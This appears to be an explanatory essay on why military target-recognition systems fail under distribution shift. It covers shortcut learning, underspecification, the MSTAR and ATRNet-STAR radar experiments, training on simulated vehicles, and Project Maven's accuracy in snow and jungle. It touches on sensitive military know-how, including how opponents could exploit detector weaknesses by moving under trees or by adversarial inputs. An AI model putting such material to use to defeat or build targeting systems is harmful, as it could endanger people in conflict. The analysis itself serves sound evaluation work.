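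If the test contains no snow, p_test(snow) is zero, so calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, and there are no snow frames to count more heavily. *DOLCE* (2025) makes the same point about a related problem, judging decision policies from old records that don't cover every region. Analysts often drop the poorly covered cases, but then they have estimated performance in a different population, which for the detector would be combat without snow. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) goes beyond the covered region by stating assumptions and working out the worst case they allow. An engineer might assume, for example, that the error in snow is at most twice the error in fog, but the resulting bound is reliable only if that assumption is.

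### Shortcuts

A detector can have a low error in one place and a high error in another because it relies on a shortcut, such as looking for the sharp edges of computer-generated tanks, and has not learned to recognise tanks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails on harder ones.

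An experiment with pictures of stars and moons shows how a system can pass its tests and still fail in the field. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network sorted new pictures with the same layout very well. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to sort by location. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). People would choose shape, but nothing in the training data favoured that rule over the other two.

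Training adjusts a model to lower its objective function, using any feature that helps. Suppose a detector is trained on footage shot in June, in which each tank has left pale marks in the dry grass while the tractors have stayed on the road. The marks are large, bright and easier to find than a hull under a tree. A detector that relies on them will do well in training and on test frames that show the same grass, but it may miss tanks in the field once fresh snow covers the marks.

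Geirhos and colleagues collected real examples of such failures from then-current research. Image classifiers recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. A system for finding pneumonia in X-rays did well at several hospitals but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, in some cases from a metal token on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there. The system thus combined a shortcut with an assumption about the share of targets, in this case pneumonia cases, and either would have been hard to notice in the overall score.

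That work is six years old, but the problem remains. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained a network on Waterbirds, a benchmark that pairs most waterbirds with water and most landbirds with land. Accuracy in the worst group was 57.3 per cent. A new way of rebalancing the training data raised it to 80.8 per cent, against 85.8 per cent when the true groups were known. Kumar's explanation is that the network handles the typical pictures with one shared rule and fits the exceptions almost one by one. It can therefore classify a duck on dry land correctly in training without having learned much about ducks, so training results can conceal a shortcut. Small disturbances to the picture change these memorised answers far more often than the others.

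*SpuriVerse*, a benchmark from 2025, collects examples of misleading features for models that handle both images and text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that two such models, with 11 and 7 billion parameters, improved on unfamiliar kinds of misleading feature as their training included more kinds, but both got worse on ordinary pictures. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the size of these effects may have changed.

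### Equal in the test, different in the snow

Two detectors trained in the same way on the same footage often fail in different places, which shortcuts alone don't explain. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace this to underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source, so the data can't determine which model the developers get.

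The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 a day when β = 0.3 and D = 10 days, but also when β = 0.4 and D = 5 days. The two models fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 15 per cent. In their own simulation, D'Amour and colleagues found fitted models whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

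The researchers then trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other arbitrary details. On the ordinary test set, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The small differences in the ordinary scores did little to predict which copies would perform well on damaged pictures.

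The same research includes a case closer to the army's new drone camera. Ten copies of a system for diagnosing eye disease differed only in their random starting point. The researchers compared two of the copies and found that their confidence scores matched actual results about equally well on four types of camera from the training data. On a fifth type, which was not in the training data, the two copies differed considerably in how well their scores matched the results.

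If an army trains fifty detectors and fields the one with the best test score, its choice may be almost random with regard to performance in snow. Later research suggests that the choice can matter even without snow. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical-image models in groups of 50 that differed only in the starting values of the last layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests could distinguish only two of the models from the best in their groups. Yet the share of patients whose diagnosis depended on which model was used ranged from 1.2 per cent in one group to 50 per cent in another. The models also agreed on some wrong answers, so their agreement does not prove that an answer is correct.

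However, across many datasets, models that score higher on ordinary tests also tend to score higher under shift, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". If this pattern always held, test scores would at least rank detectors correctly. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes it as a useful heuristic that fails on some benchmarks. The paper's experiments varied how strongly the source of the data was associated with the label. Accuracy in the worst-performing group varied widely between training runs, and the ordinary test result did not predict it. The size of the shift predicted it much better.

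### Three shifts and an opponent

Engineers classify shifts by which part of the data changes. Each case has an input x, such as a picture, and a correct label y. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the usual definitions in terms of probabilities.

In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the picture, stays the same. Typical causes are snow, a new camera and a vibrating sensor mount. The correct label for a tank in snow is still "tank", but the detector may never have learned what a tank looks like in snow.

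In a *label shift*, the share of each label, p(y), changes while the appearance of each type of object, p(x|y), stays the same. The drop in targets from one in two to one in a hundred was purely a label shift.

In a *concept shift*, p(y|x) changes, so the same picture has a new correct label. For example, if the opponent captures thirty of the home army's tanks, the correct label for a picture of such a tank may change from "friend" to "enemy".

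The remedy depends on the type of shift. After a covariate shift, the old labels are still right, and the team mainly needs pictures from the new conditions. After a label shift, correcting the scores may be enough. After a concept shift, the old labels are wrong for the new conditions, and training on more of the old examples makes matters worse. In February, the army will probably meet all three at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, uses the term "subpopulation shift" for a change in the weights of the groups, as in the desert-and-snow example. It also makes clear that no method can promise good performance in a new environment without some known relation between that environment and the old one.

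An opponent can cause any of these shifts in response to the detector. For example, tank crews who keep losing vehicles in the open will move under trees. In the formula, p_field(c) then depends on the detector. If the crews could always operate in the condition where the detector does worst, the field error would be 40 per cent, whatever the mix was on the first day. Even if the team measured the opponent's habits perfectly before the war, its weights could be wrong a month into it.

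Crews can't always keep their tanks under trees, because tanks need roads and fuel and move slowly through woodland. The crews also have to work out what the drones are missing. The army using the drones may even be pleased to force enemy tanks into the woods, in which case the detector would have military value despite its poor error rate.

Kapusta and colleagues warn that an adversary can also create new conditions by designing inputs to deceive a learning system, for example by changing a few pixels of an image or feeding false data to a decision aid. They call for testers to play the attacker. This is a better test than waiting for deception to turn up in the data by chance, but testers can try only the deceptions they think of.

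### Why high confidence is no warning

The detector often gives high-confidence scores even in unfamiliar surroundings. In a simple classifier, the score is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the total evidence for a tank. If typical tanks in training reach s = 2, they score 0.88. A metal barn with longer and straighter edges than any tank might reach s = 6 and score 0.998. The classifier doesn't separately measure how closely the barn resembles its training images, so the least familiar object in view can get the highest score.

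Calibration doesn't prevent this, because engineers check it on the mix of cases in the test data. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that many calibration methods struggle to keep confidence in line with accuracy when the data shifts. *When to Trust a PFN* describes a different failure, in which a tabular model's output can settle on one fixed set of probabilities for all inputs very far from the training data.

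Researchers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy in the field using scores from unlabelled field data. This would be useful to an army, which gets plenty of footage but few confirmed labels. But *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that such methods take all their evidence from the model under evaluation, so a shift in the data that biases the model's predictions also biases the evidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting performance under shift, found that they did reasonably well on groups without strong misleading correlations but failed on groups with them, where the model was most likely to be relying on a shortcut.

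If the detector's confidence scores drop sharply on the first snowy morning, something has probably gone wrong, but the officer can't conclude from high scores that the detector is working.

### Would a larger random test set solve the problem?

A natural reply is that the team simply tested too little. With enough randomly chosen frames, even rare conditions should turn up.

The reply is right if the frames are a random sample of the field, because such a sample would have the right mix of conditions and a larger one would give a more precise answer. It is also partly right about rare conditions. If one frame in a thousand in the army's archive shows snow, a random sample of a million frames will include about a thousand snowy ones, enough for a good estimate of the system's error in snow.

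An army usually draws its random sample from the footage it already has. With 1,000 frames in a 90/10 mix, the measured error of 7.6 per cent has a margin of under two percentage points. Using 100,000 frames narrows the margin to about 0.2 points but leaves the result more than 21 points below the field error. The same limit applies to the rule of three. If the team runs 30,000 trials without failure instead of 300, the bound for the tested mix drops from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. But if a fifth of field cases are untested, the overall bound drops only from 20.8 to about 20 per cent.

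Making a dataset larger doesn't remove shortcuts either. If every tank in the archive has left marks in the grass, every tank in a random sample from it will have done so too. Geirhos and colleagues observed that systematic biases persist even in very large and varied datasets, so these usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because companies can test them on the roads where they will drive. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) discuss a study of 7.14 million miles driven by driverless Waymo cars. Even in that study, a comparison with human drivers holds only for matching places, roads and conditions. Lin, Guo and colleagues argue that more data improve an evaluation only if the data reduce uncertainty about how the observations relate to the claim. For example, millions of miles in a sunny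 city would provide little evidence for a claim about mountain roads in winter.

Some conditions are so rare in the available data that test results for them can be misleading. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared ways of correcting models when the smallest groups had only two examples in nearly all the datasets. Scores on the data used to choose between models clearly overstated the final performance, and sometimes led to the wrong settings. A detector that is wrong 40 per cent of the time in snow will get two snowy frames right 36 per cent of the time, so a team that tries twenty such versions can expect several to get both frames right.

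A team with a fixed budget is better off choosing frames by condition than sampling them at random. Suppose it takes 500 desert frames and 500 from snow or woodland, then reweights the results to the 30/70 field mix. The margin of error is about three percentage points. A random sample from the 90/10 archive would need about 4,900 frames to match that. If the army later moves to a theatre with a different mix, the team can change the weights and reuse the same results. Neither sample helps with a condition missing from the archive, and choosing frames by condition works only for conditions that someone on the team has thought to list.

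## What do experiments on target recognition show?

The error rates for desert and snow in the previous section are invented. To get measured rates, an outsider needs both the images and the test design. The public dataset that researchers have used most is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of 1990s US radar images of military vehicles. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies on recognising targets in such images still rely on it.

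The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into a picture. It works at night and through cloud. Metal reflects the pulses strongly, so a tank appears as a cluster of bright points. The tank also blocks the pulses, which leaves a dark shadow behind it. Engineers call the speckled ground around it clutter. A small difference in a vehicle's shape can change the bright points a lot. They also change when the vehicle turns, so a network needs examples of each vehicle from many directions.

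### Ten vehicles on grass

Sandia National Laboratory collected the MSTAR radar images from the air over flat grassland, at a resolution of 0.3 metres. The usual test has ten types of vehicle, including tanks, troop carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer, seen from almost every compass direction. Networks train on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal (the depression angle), and are tested on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Good networks name the vehicle correctly in about 99 per cent of the test images.

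The two sets differ very little apart from those two degrees. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, point out that both sets show exactly the same vehicles, with the same equipment, in the same positions. Researchers call this arrangement *standard operating conditions*.

Under *extended operating conditions*, the training and test images deliberately differ. The view may be steeper, the vehicle may be another version of the same type, or there may be more noise, a coarser resolution or different clutter. Researchers have used more than 50 standard and extended set-ups on MSTAR, and Liu and colleagues complain that the lack of an agreed protocol makes it hard to compare methods. Many methods already score near the maximum in the popular set-ups, including some with a change of angle or vehicle version. Other set-ups are still difficult.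 For example, a small network called A-ConvNet does well in many set-ups but performs poorly with noise. A high score under extended operating conditions therefore means little unless the reader knows which conditions were tested.

Some of these tests also edit the old images instead of using new ones. To imitate a partly hidden vehicle, researchers usually set part of the image to zero. In real radar images, a building can put the vehicle in shadow, and a nearby tree can add bright reflections, which a patch of zeros does not reproduce.

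### Naming the vehicle from the ground

Some methods still classify MSTAR images well when the targets are hidden, as Belloni, Balleri and colleagues noted in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (2017). Researchers had questioned the data earlier. In 2004, Schumacher and Rosenbach compared results on MSTAR with results on a British dataset whose vehicles stood off-centre against stronger clutter. Later researchers cite a 2005 paper by Schumacher and Schiller, among others, for the finding that classifiers beat random guessing on patches of bare ground.

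A model can identify a vehicle from the ground around it because the vehicles stayed in the same place for the training and test images. Grass varies in height, density and water content, all of which affect how it reflects radar, so the patch around one tank can have a recognisable brightness and texture. Using the patch to identify the tank is a shortcut of the kind described in the previous section.

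Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much networks use each of three regions of an image: the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among players, and treated the regions as the players. They covered the regions with noise in every combination and recorded the network's score for the correct vehicle each time. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score from uncovering it, across all possible orders of uncovering the three regions.

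Suppose a network scores 0 with the whole image covered and 12 with all of it visible. It scores 4 with only the clutter visible, 5 with only the vehicle, 2 with only the shadow, 10 with clutter and vehicle, 6 with clutter and shadow, and 7 with vehicle and shadow. Uncovering the clutter then adds 4 points if it is uncovered first, 5 if second, after the vehicle, 4 if second, after the shadow, and 5 if last. The clutter's value is the average over the six possible orders. It comes first in two of them and last in two, so its value is (2 × 4 + 5 + 4 + 2 × 5)/6 = 4.5, which is 37.5 per cent of the total.

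Li and colleagues did this for eight real networks that scored between 93 and 98 per cent on the ordinary test. The clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent and was larger than the vehicle's in four of the eight networks. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the best test score, 98.2 per cent, so a team choosing by test score would have picked it, but it also relied most on the clutter, whose share was 49.7 per cent against 27.4 per cent for the vehicle.

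With A-ConvNet, the vehicle's share was negative for the four types that stood out least from the ground, so covering the vehicle up tended to help the network recognise it.

Networks could identify a vehicle's type partly from the ratio of its average brightness to that of the surrounding clutter, because this ratio differed between types in the same way in the training and test images. Li and colleagues removed this clue by rescaling the clutter in each image so that the ratio was a random value between about 3.5 and 5. The networks then relied less on the clutter, but the larger ones still used its texture, which the rescaling did not change.

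These shares are approximate because they depend on what the researchers put in place of a covered region, and because the outlines of the regions came from 3D models that don't always match the images. The researchers also didn't test recognition of the tanks in another field, so the shares don't measure how far accuracy would fall there. But they agree with the older results on hidden vehicles, which came from a different method. Belloni and colleagues responded to the problem by building a new dataset from scale models in a laboratory, with different backgrounds for the training and test images.

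### The network that learned the weather

People often illustrate this kind of error with a story. The army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs of a wood, and it works perfectly in tests. Then someone notices that all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones, so the network has learned to recognise the weather. In some versions it has learned the time of day.

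The events in the neural net tank story probably never happened, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by Gwern, who found that people usually tell the story without a source. Gwern's summary, which Mateos (2017) reposted to a mailing list, collects versions going back to 1992 and two related anecdotes from the 1960s. The versions contradict one another in the way urban legends do, and Gwern thinks the story probably began as speculation.

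Even the 1992 version, in "What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do", introduces the story as a "legend". The blog post *Detecting Tanks* quotes the passage, which sets the events in the early days of the perceptron, a simple forerunner of today's neural networks. An online discussion, *machine learning and unintended consequences*, found no earlier printed version, only a 1998 telling with a warning that the story might be apocryphal.

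Such a network may still have existed, since an unpublished military experiment from the 1960s could easily have left no trace. But we do not need to rely on the story, because MSTAR is a documented case of much the same error, involving grass instead of clouds.

### Forty vehicles in five places

Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. It contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on sandstone and on bare soil. A drone carried the radar at heights of 120 to 400 metres and pointed it down at four angles from 15 to 60 degrees. Eight people collected the data over six months, and then 14 annotators and two inspectors worked on the labels for about four months.

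Liu and colleagues' dataset comes in two coordinate systems, and each version has about 97,000 pictures, almost seven times MSTAR's 14,557. They give the size as 194,324 images, ten times that of any earlier vehicle set, but this total counts nearly every picture twice.

The dataset allows researchers to change one condition at a time. In the scene experiment, for example, networks were trained on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on the same vehicle types in city, factory and woodland scenes. Liu and colleagues compared ten methods, and the table gives their accuracy in per cent. SARATR-X was pre-trained on many unlabelled radar images before this training. HiViT has the same architecture without the radar pre-training.

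| Change between training and test | Training images | Best of ten methods | SARATR-X | HiViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 86.8 |
| Radar frequency band | 27,711 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 70.7 |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 24,361 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 67.1 |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30–60° | 24,361 | 43.1 | 39.9 | 31.4 |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 19,584 | 33.6 | 19.5 | 15.8 |
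| Direction, from a 60° arc to the other 300° | 18,636 | 29.0 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The harder experiments had fewer training images, but that alone does not explain their low scores. The polarisation and depression-angle experiments had the same number of training images, and their best scores were 84.6 and 43.1 per cent respectively.

Accuracy fell further as the view moved away from the training angle. ConvNeXt, the best method in the depression-angle experiment, scored 63 per cent at 30 degrees, 45 per cent at 45 degrees and 21 per cent at 60 degrees. In the direction experiment, the training images showed each vehicle only from directions between 0 and 60 degrees. The networks did best between 300 and 360 degrees, with a top score of 47 per cent, probably because one side of a vehicle is roughly a mirror image of the other.

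The results were worst in woodland. ConvNeXt and SARATR-X, which had excellent scores on the random split, correctly identified 4.2 and 2.7 per cent of the vehicles there, while random guessing among the 40 types would get 2.5 per cent. HDANet, which learns to outline the vehicle as well as name it, did best in woodland, at 27.6 per cent. It ranked only fifth of the ten methods on the random split, so someone choosing by ordinary test score would have passed it over. D'Amour and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary test scores when they compared copies of one network.

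The high scores at the top of the table are open to doubt. The radar recorded four polarisations, so the dataset has about four pictures of each view, showing the same car on the same spot from the same angle. In the polarisation experiment, the network was trained on one of the four and tested on the other three. A network that had memorised the ground in the training pictures could probably still use some of that information to recognise the cars in the test.

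The random split may have the same problem. If Liu and colleagues assigned pictures one by one, with 70 per cent going to training, about 97 per cent of test pictures (1 − 0.3³) would have at least one of their three closely related companions in the training data. This doesn't make the other experiments any easier, but the drop from 96 to 34 per cent may overstate the effect of the change of scene alone, since some of the 96 per cent probably didn't reflect an ability to recognise cars.

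The low scores also need careful reading because they don't separate minor errors from serious ones. A network that confuses two makes of small car loses as many points as one that mistakes a small car for a bus, though a soldier would worry far more about the second mistake. Liu and colleagues also ran a test in which methods had to find the vehicle in the picture as well as name it. When the scene changed, the best score fell from 95.5 to 37.2 on a measure that combines missed vehicles and false alarms, so the problem persists when the task is closer to what a drone has to do.

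### What pre-training changes

The comparison between SARATR-X and HiViT partly supports the expectation that a model pre-trained on many images will depend less on the particular site where its training targets were imaged. Pre-training on radar images added 18.5 percentage points when the frequency band changed and 17.5 when the polarisation changed, but less than four when the scene or the direction changed. In woodland, SARATR-X did slightly worse than HiViT.

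So pre-training helped most when the sensor changed but the vehicle stood in the same kind of place. The reason isn't clear from these results. One guess is that changing the radar band alters the whole image in a fairly regular way, which a model can learn from any radar images, whereas a tree beside a lorry hides some of the lorry's bright points and adds others in a way that depends on the particular tree.

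Pre-training on ordinary photographs can also make a large difference. Li and colleagues report that ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 55 per cent on MSTAR's test set without it and 98 per cent with it. The pre-trained model also relied less on clutter, but half of its score still came from the ground.

Liu and colleagues also pre-trained models on their dataset, then gave them five labelled examples of each type from other radar datasets. The pre-training helped considerably with vehicles and aircraft but made little difference with ships at sea. Large and varied datasets therefore seem to help with related targets. SARATR-X, which dates from 2025, shows a small improvement in new scenes, and later models may do better. Liu and colleagues write that they have found no good method for handling changes of scene or angle.

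### Training on simulated tanks

An army that can't photograph a rival's tank may still have a 3D model of it, which a program can use to simulate the tank's radar echo from every direction. Simulation also removes MSTAR's problem with the grass, because the program can put any vehicle on any ground. However, simulated images rely on the kinds of assumption described earlier.

SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) is the standard test of how much those assumptions matter. The US Air Force Research Laboratory released it in 2019 with about 1,300 pairs of images, one measured and one simulated, of the same vehicle from the same angle. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained networks only on the simulated images and tested them only on the measured ones. A plain network was 64 per cent accurate. Adding random noise and using other methods of reducing overfitting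 raised accuracy to about 91 per cent, and averaging several networks raised it to almost 95 per cent.

This result is weaker evidence for simulation than it looked, because the laboratory had prepared the simulations with 3D models of the actual vehicles from the MSTAR flights and had used notes and photographs to match their equipment. It had also shifted each measured image until the vehicle lined up with its simulated counterpart. Camus and colleagues object that this requires knowing which vehicle is in the image, which is what the network is supposed to identify. The dataset also covers only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle. Its simulated ground is less realistic than its simulated vehicles. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes the ground as a uniform rough surface that differs noticeably from the measured ground.

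In 2022, Camus and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3D models from the internet, one for each of MSTAR's ten types. The models had errors like those an intelligence service might make about a foreign vehicle. The lorry was 40 centimetres too long, the bulldozer's blade was up instead of down, and a wooden log on the back of the anti-aircraft vehicle had the radar properties of metal. The researchers trained the same kind of network 50 times for each technique and tested it on measured images from all directions.

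The plain network's accuracy was 24 per cent, compared with 64 per cent on SAMPLE. The combination of techniques that had done best on SAMPLE fell from 91 per cent to 20 per cent. Moving the simulated vehicles around at random during training helped, because the networks no longer depended on the vehicles being exactly in the centre. Even then, the best technique reached 54 per cent, and the combination that had done best on SAMPLE reached 31 per cent. Training went smoothly every time, so the developers would have had no warning before they saw real images.

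Camus and colleagues then reached 75 per cent with the same simulated images, so the simulation was apparently not too poor to train on. They varied the ground, the noise, the resolution and the vehicle's position at random, so that the network couldn't rely on any of them. They also altered each training image slightly in whatever way would confuse the network most, a technique called adversarial training.

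The gap has narrowed further since. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, used two simulators with different simplifications, hoping that the errors of one would partly offset those of the other. Networks trained on images from both reached almost 88 per cent accuracy on the MSTAR measurements.

Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, reached 86 per cent accuracy by training on images from one fast simulator, which produced 21,600 images in under ten minutes on a single graphics card. They then studied the effect of the ground under the vehicle. Radar waves bounce between the ground and the hull before they return, so rougher ground changes how the vehicle itself appears. When the training images left out this variation, accuracy could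 fall by more than 4 per cent. Simulating each image on 30 different surfaces raised accuracy to 87 per cent.

This is a large improvement in four years, and the 87 per cent is in one respect more impressive than the 99 per cent that networks reach after training on real MSTAR images. A network trained only on simulated vehicles on randomly varied ground cannot have learned which patch of grass goes with which tank, so it has to rely mostly on the vehicle itself.

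But these researchers and others have been testing on the same MSTAR images for years, so they are more likely to have kept methods that happen to suit those images. The simulations also copied the characteristics of the MSTAR radar, which is reasonable for an army that knows its own sensor but doesn't help if it switches to another. Scalian DS, which makes the simulators, employs most of the researchers. It would be useful for an independent group to repeat the work on vehicles that nobody has tuned a method for.

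If some real measurements are available, a second network can learn to make simulated images look more like them. This has given results of almost 95 per cent. The method is less useful for a new enemy vehicle. Camus and colleagues found that such a network couldn't improve images of vehicle types it had not seen.

In all these tests, the vehicle is also always one of the ten. A network that can only answer with one of ten names will give one of them to a combine harvester. In *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio added the remaining public MSTAR vehicles to the dataset so that researchers could test for this. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025) uses a similar test. The training images are mostly simulated, with a small sample of measured ones, and some vehicles appear only in the test. The system should reject those as unknown.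 This is more like a road in wartime, where much of the traffic belongs to none of the classes the system was trained on.

### From the vehicle park to the front

All of these images come from people who arranged the vehicles to be seen and did not try to hide them. For ATRNet-STAR, they kept the vehicles a set distance apart and mostly flew between eight in the evening and two in the morning, in light wind and without rain. Camouflage nets, wrecks and decoys might make recognition harder than any of the figures above suggest, but we can't tell from the experiments by how much.

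In another way, the tests are harsher than real life. Liu and colleagues deliberately trained networks on narrow data, such as images showing only bare soil or only one side of a lorry, to see the effect of each change. A real programme preparing for woodland would mix its training conditions, and the result would probably lie somewhere between the top and the bottom of the table. A drone can also fly round a vehicle and look again from an angle covered in its training, while the networks in the table had to identify the vehicle from one picture.

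The exact percentages, such as the best network's 34 per cent in new scenes, therefore shouldn't be applied to a fielded system. The order of difficulty seems more likely to carry over. New surroundings and new viewing angles reduced performance far more than a new frequency band did, even in a model with extensive radar pre-training. This evidence comes mainly from one dataset, and the shared views in the polarisation experiment exaggerate the contrast. But the simulation results point the same way, since rougher ground or a wrongly placed turret can change a vehicle's radar picture enough to matter.

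Radar images also differ from photographs in that they contain no colour and change more with viewing angle. A camera-based system might perform better from a new angle and worse in snow or darkness, so the drone detector from the earlier sections would need its own experiments.

Armed forces may have much better data than the public. MSTAR's public release leaves out part of the collection, and a classified set could show the same tank on many kinds of ground, but outsiders can't check whether one does. But MSTAR was a defence project run by specialists, and they imaged each vehicle from nearly every compass direction but left the vehicles on the same grass for the test.

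## What has happened when military systems met conditions nobody planned for?

Armed forces seldom publish field results in as much detail as Liu and colleagues did for their radar experiments. Most public evidence on learning systems in the field comes from officers' remarks and journalists' interviews. The best-documented failures are older and involve Patriot, an air-defence system that follows rules written by engineers. Patriot had no training data, so its failures show how much harm wrong assumptions about use can do even without biased data.

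### A missile seen from above

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program was trained on data from one sensor, which viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It was then given data from a different sensor, which was used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* that the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence was about 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the choice of training data rather than the algorithm.

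His explanation fits the radar experiments, in which accuracy also fell steeply as the view moved away from the training angle. But in his example the sensor, the number of missiles and the angle all changed together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A program trained only on single missiles might miss the others in a group even from the training angle.

Simpson also gave no sample size. If the program got 5 pictures right out of 20, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 9 and 49 per cent. If it got 100 right out of 400, the range would be about 21 to 29 per cent. Even 49 per cent is far below the program's stated confidence of 90 per cent, so the evidence that it was overconfident is stronger than the evidence for its exact accuracy. An analyst who believed the scores would have expected one answer in ten to be wrong, but about three in four were wrong.

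Air Force Times made the test sound more dramatic in 2026, when it wrote that the program scored about 25 per cent "in real conditions". Defense One had described an experimental program in a test. The fault could have been training-data bias or transfer-context bias, depending on whether the developers had ever meant the program to work from overhead, which Simpson didn't mention.

### From the desert to the snow

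More is known about Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It has grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines many sources of intelligence and helps staff choose targets. Much of the public account comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who wrote a book about the project.

Project Maven's first algorithms went to Somalia, where they did badly even though the project had chosen to deploy them there. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software judged each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off and distracted the analysts. It also marked almost everything. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that special operators disconnected the software. They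 later found some uses for it, and during one live raid an algorithm spotted a person in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Some of these problems came from immature software, and better footage of Somalia would not have stopped the flickering.

The later failures have more to do with where the data came from. Maven trained its algorithms largely on drone footage from the Middle East, because US drones were already flying there. Manson said in a 2026 interview with The Wire China that the algorithms eventually became good enough in desert conditions, but that accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green.

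When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms failed on tanks and on objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so they were no use for assessing damage after a strike. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent.

The Americans then collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain their algorithms, and the scores began to recover. This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that the training data had been a large part of the problem, since the vendors may have improved the software at the same time. A column of tanks on a road is also easier to detect than a single tank in a wood, and Manson didn't say how far the scores recovered.

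The best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) cites them as showing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, and that Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Air Force Times describes the same figures as accuracy on objects in general, with a rate below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

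Neither account gives a figure for the soldiers in snow, where they presumably do worse too. It may be fair to compare their 84 per cent with Maven's 60 per cent, but not with its 30 per cent in snow. The 60 per cent is an average over an unknown mix of images. Maven's score on images without snow would be 60 per cent if none of the mix showed snow, and about 67 per cent if a fifth of it did. Neither account mentions false alarms, so a reader can't work out how often Maven's marks were correct.

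These figures are two years old, and Manson's 2026 interviews don't directly update them, but they do describe how the project prepared for a particular opponent, China. From 2023 Maven's staff collected many images of Chinese vessels, and in 2025 they showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm recognising a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that, despite all the data, accuracy at sea was still not where anyone would want it.

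Ocean spray was one cause of failure on drone boats with a single camera, where a drop on the lens could interrupt the tracking of a ship. A second lens might fix this, but more training images of Chinese destroyers would not. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson adds that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on American drones. She attributes this partly to algorithms that arrived late, vendors who preferred their own software, and the difficulty of fitting one algorithm to many types of drone.

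Most of these accounts are weak as measurements. The interviews, the podcast and the book review all depend on Manson's reporting, and Bloomberg's 2024 figures may share sources with her book, since she works there. She also reports that the Maven team struggled to test accuracy because it had no baseline for human performance. Some service members who volunteered to label the footage became so frustrated that they wrote obscenities on it.

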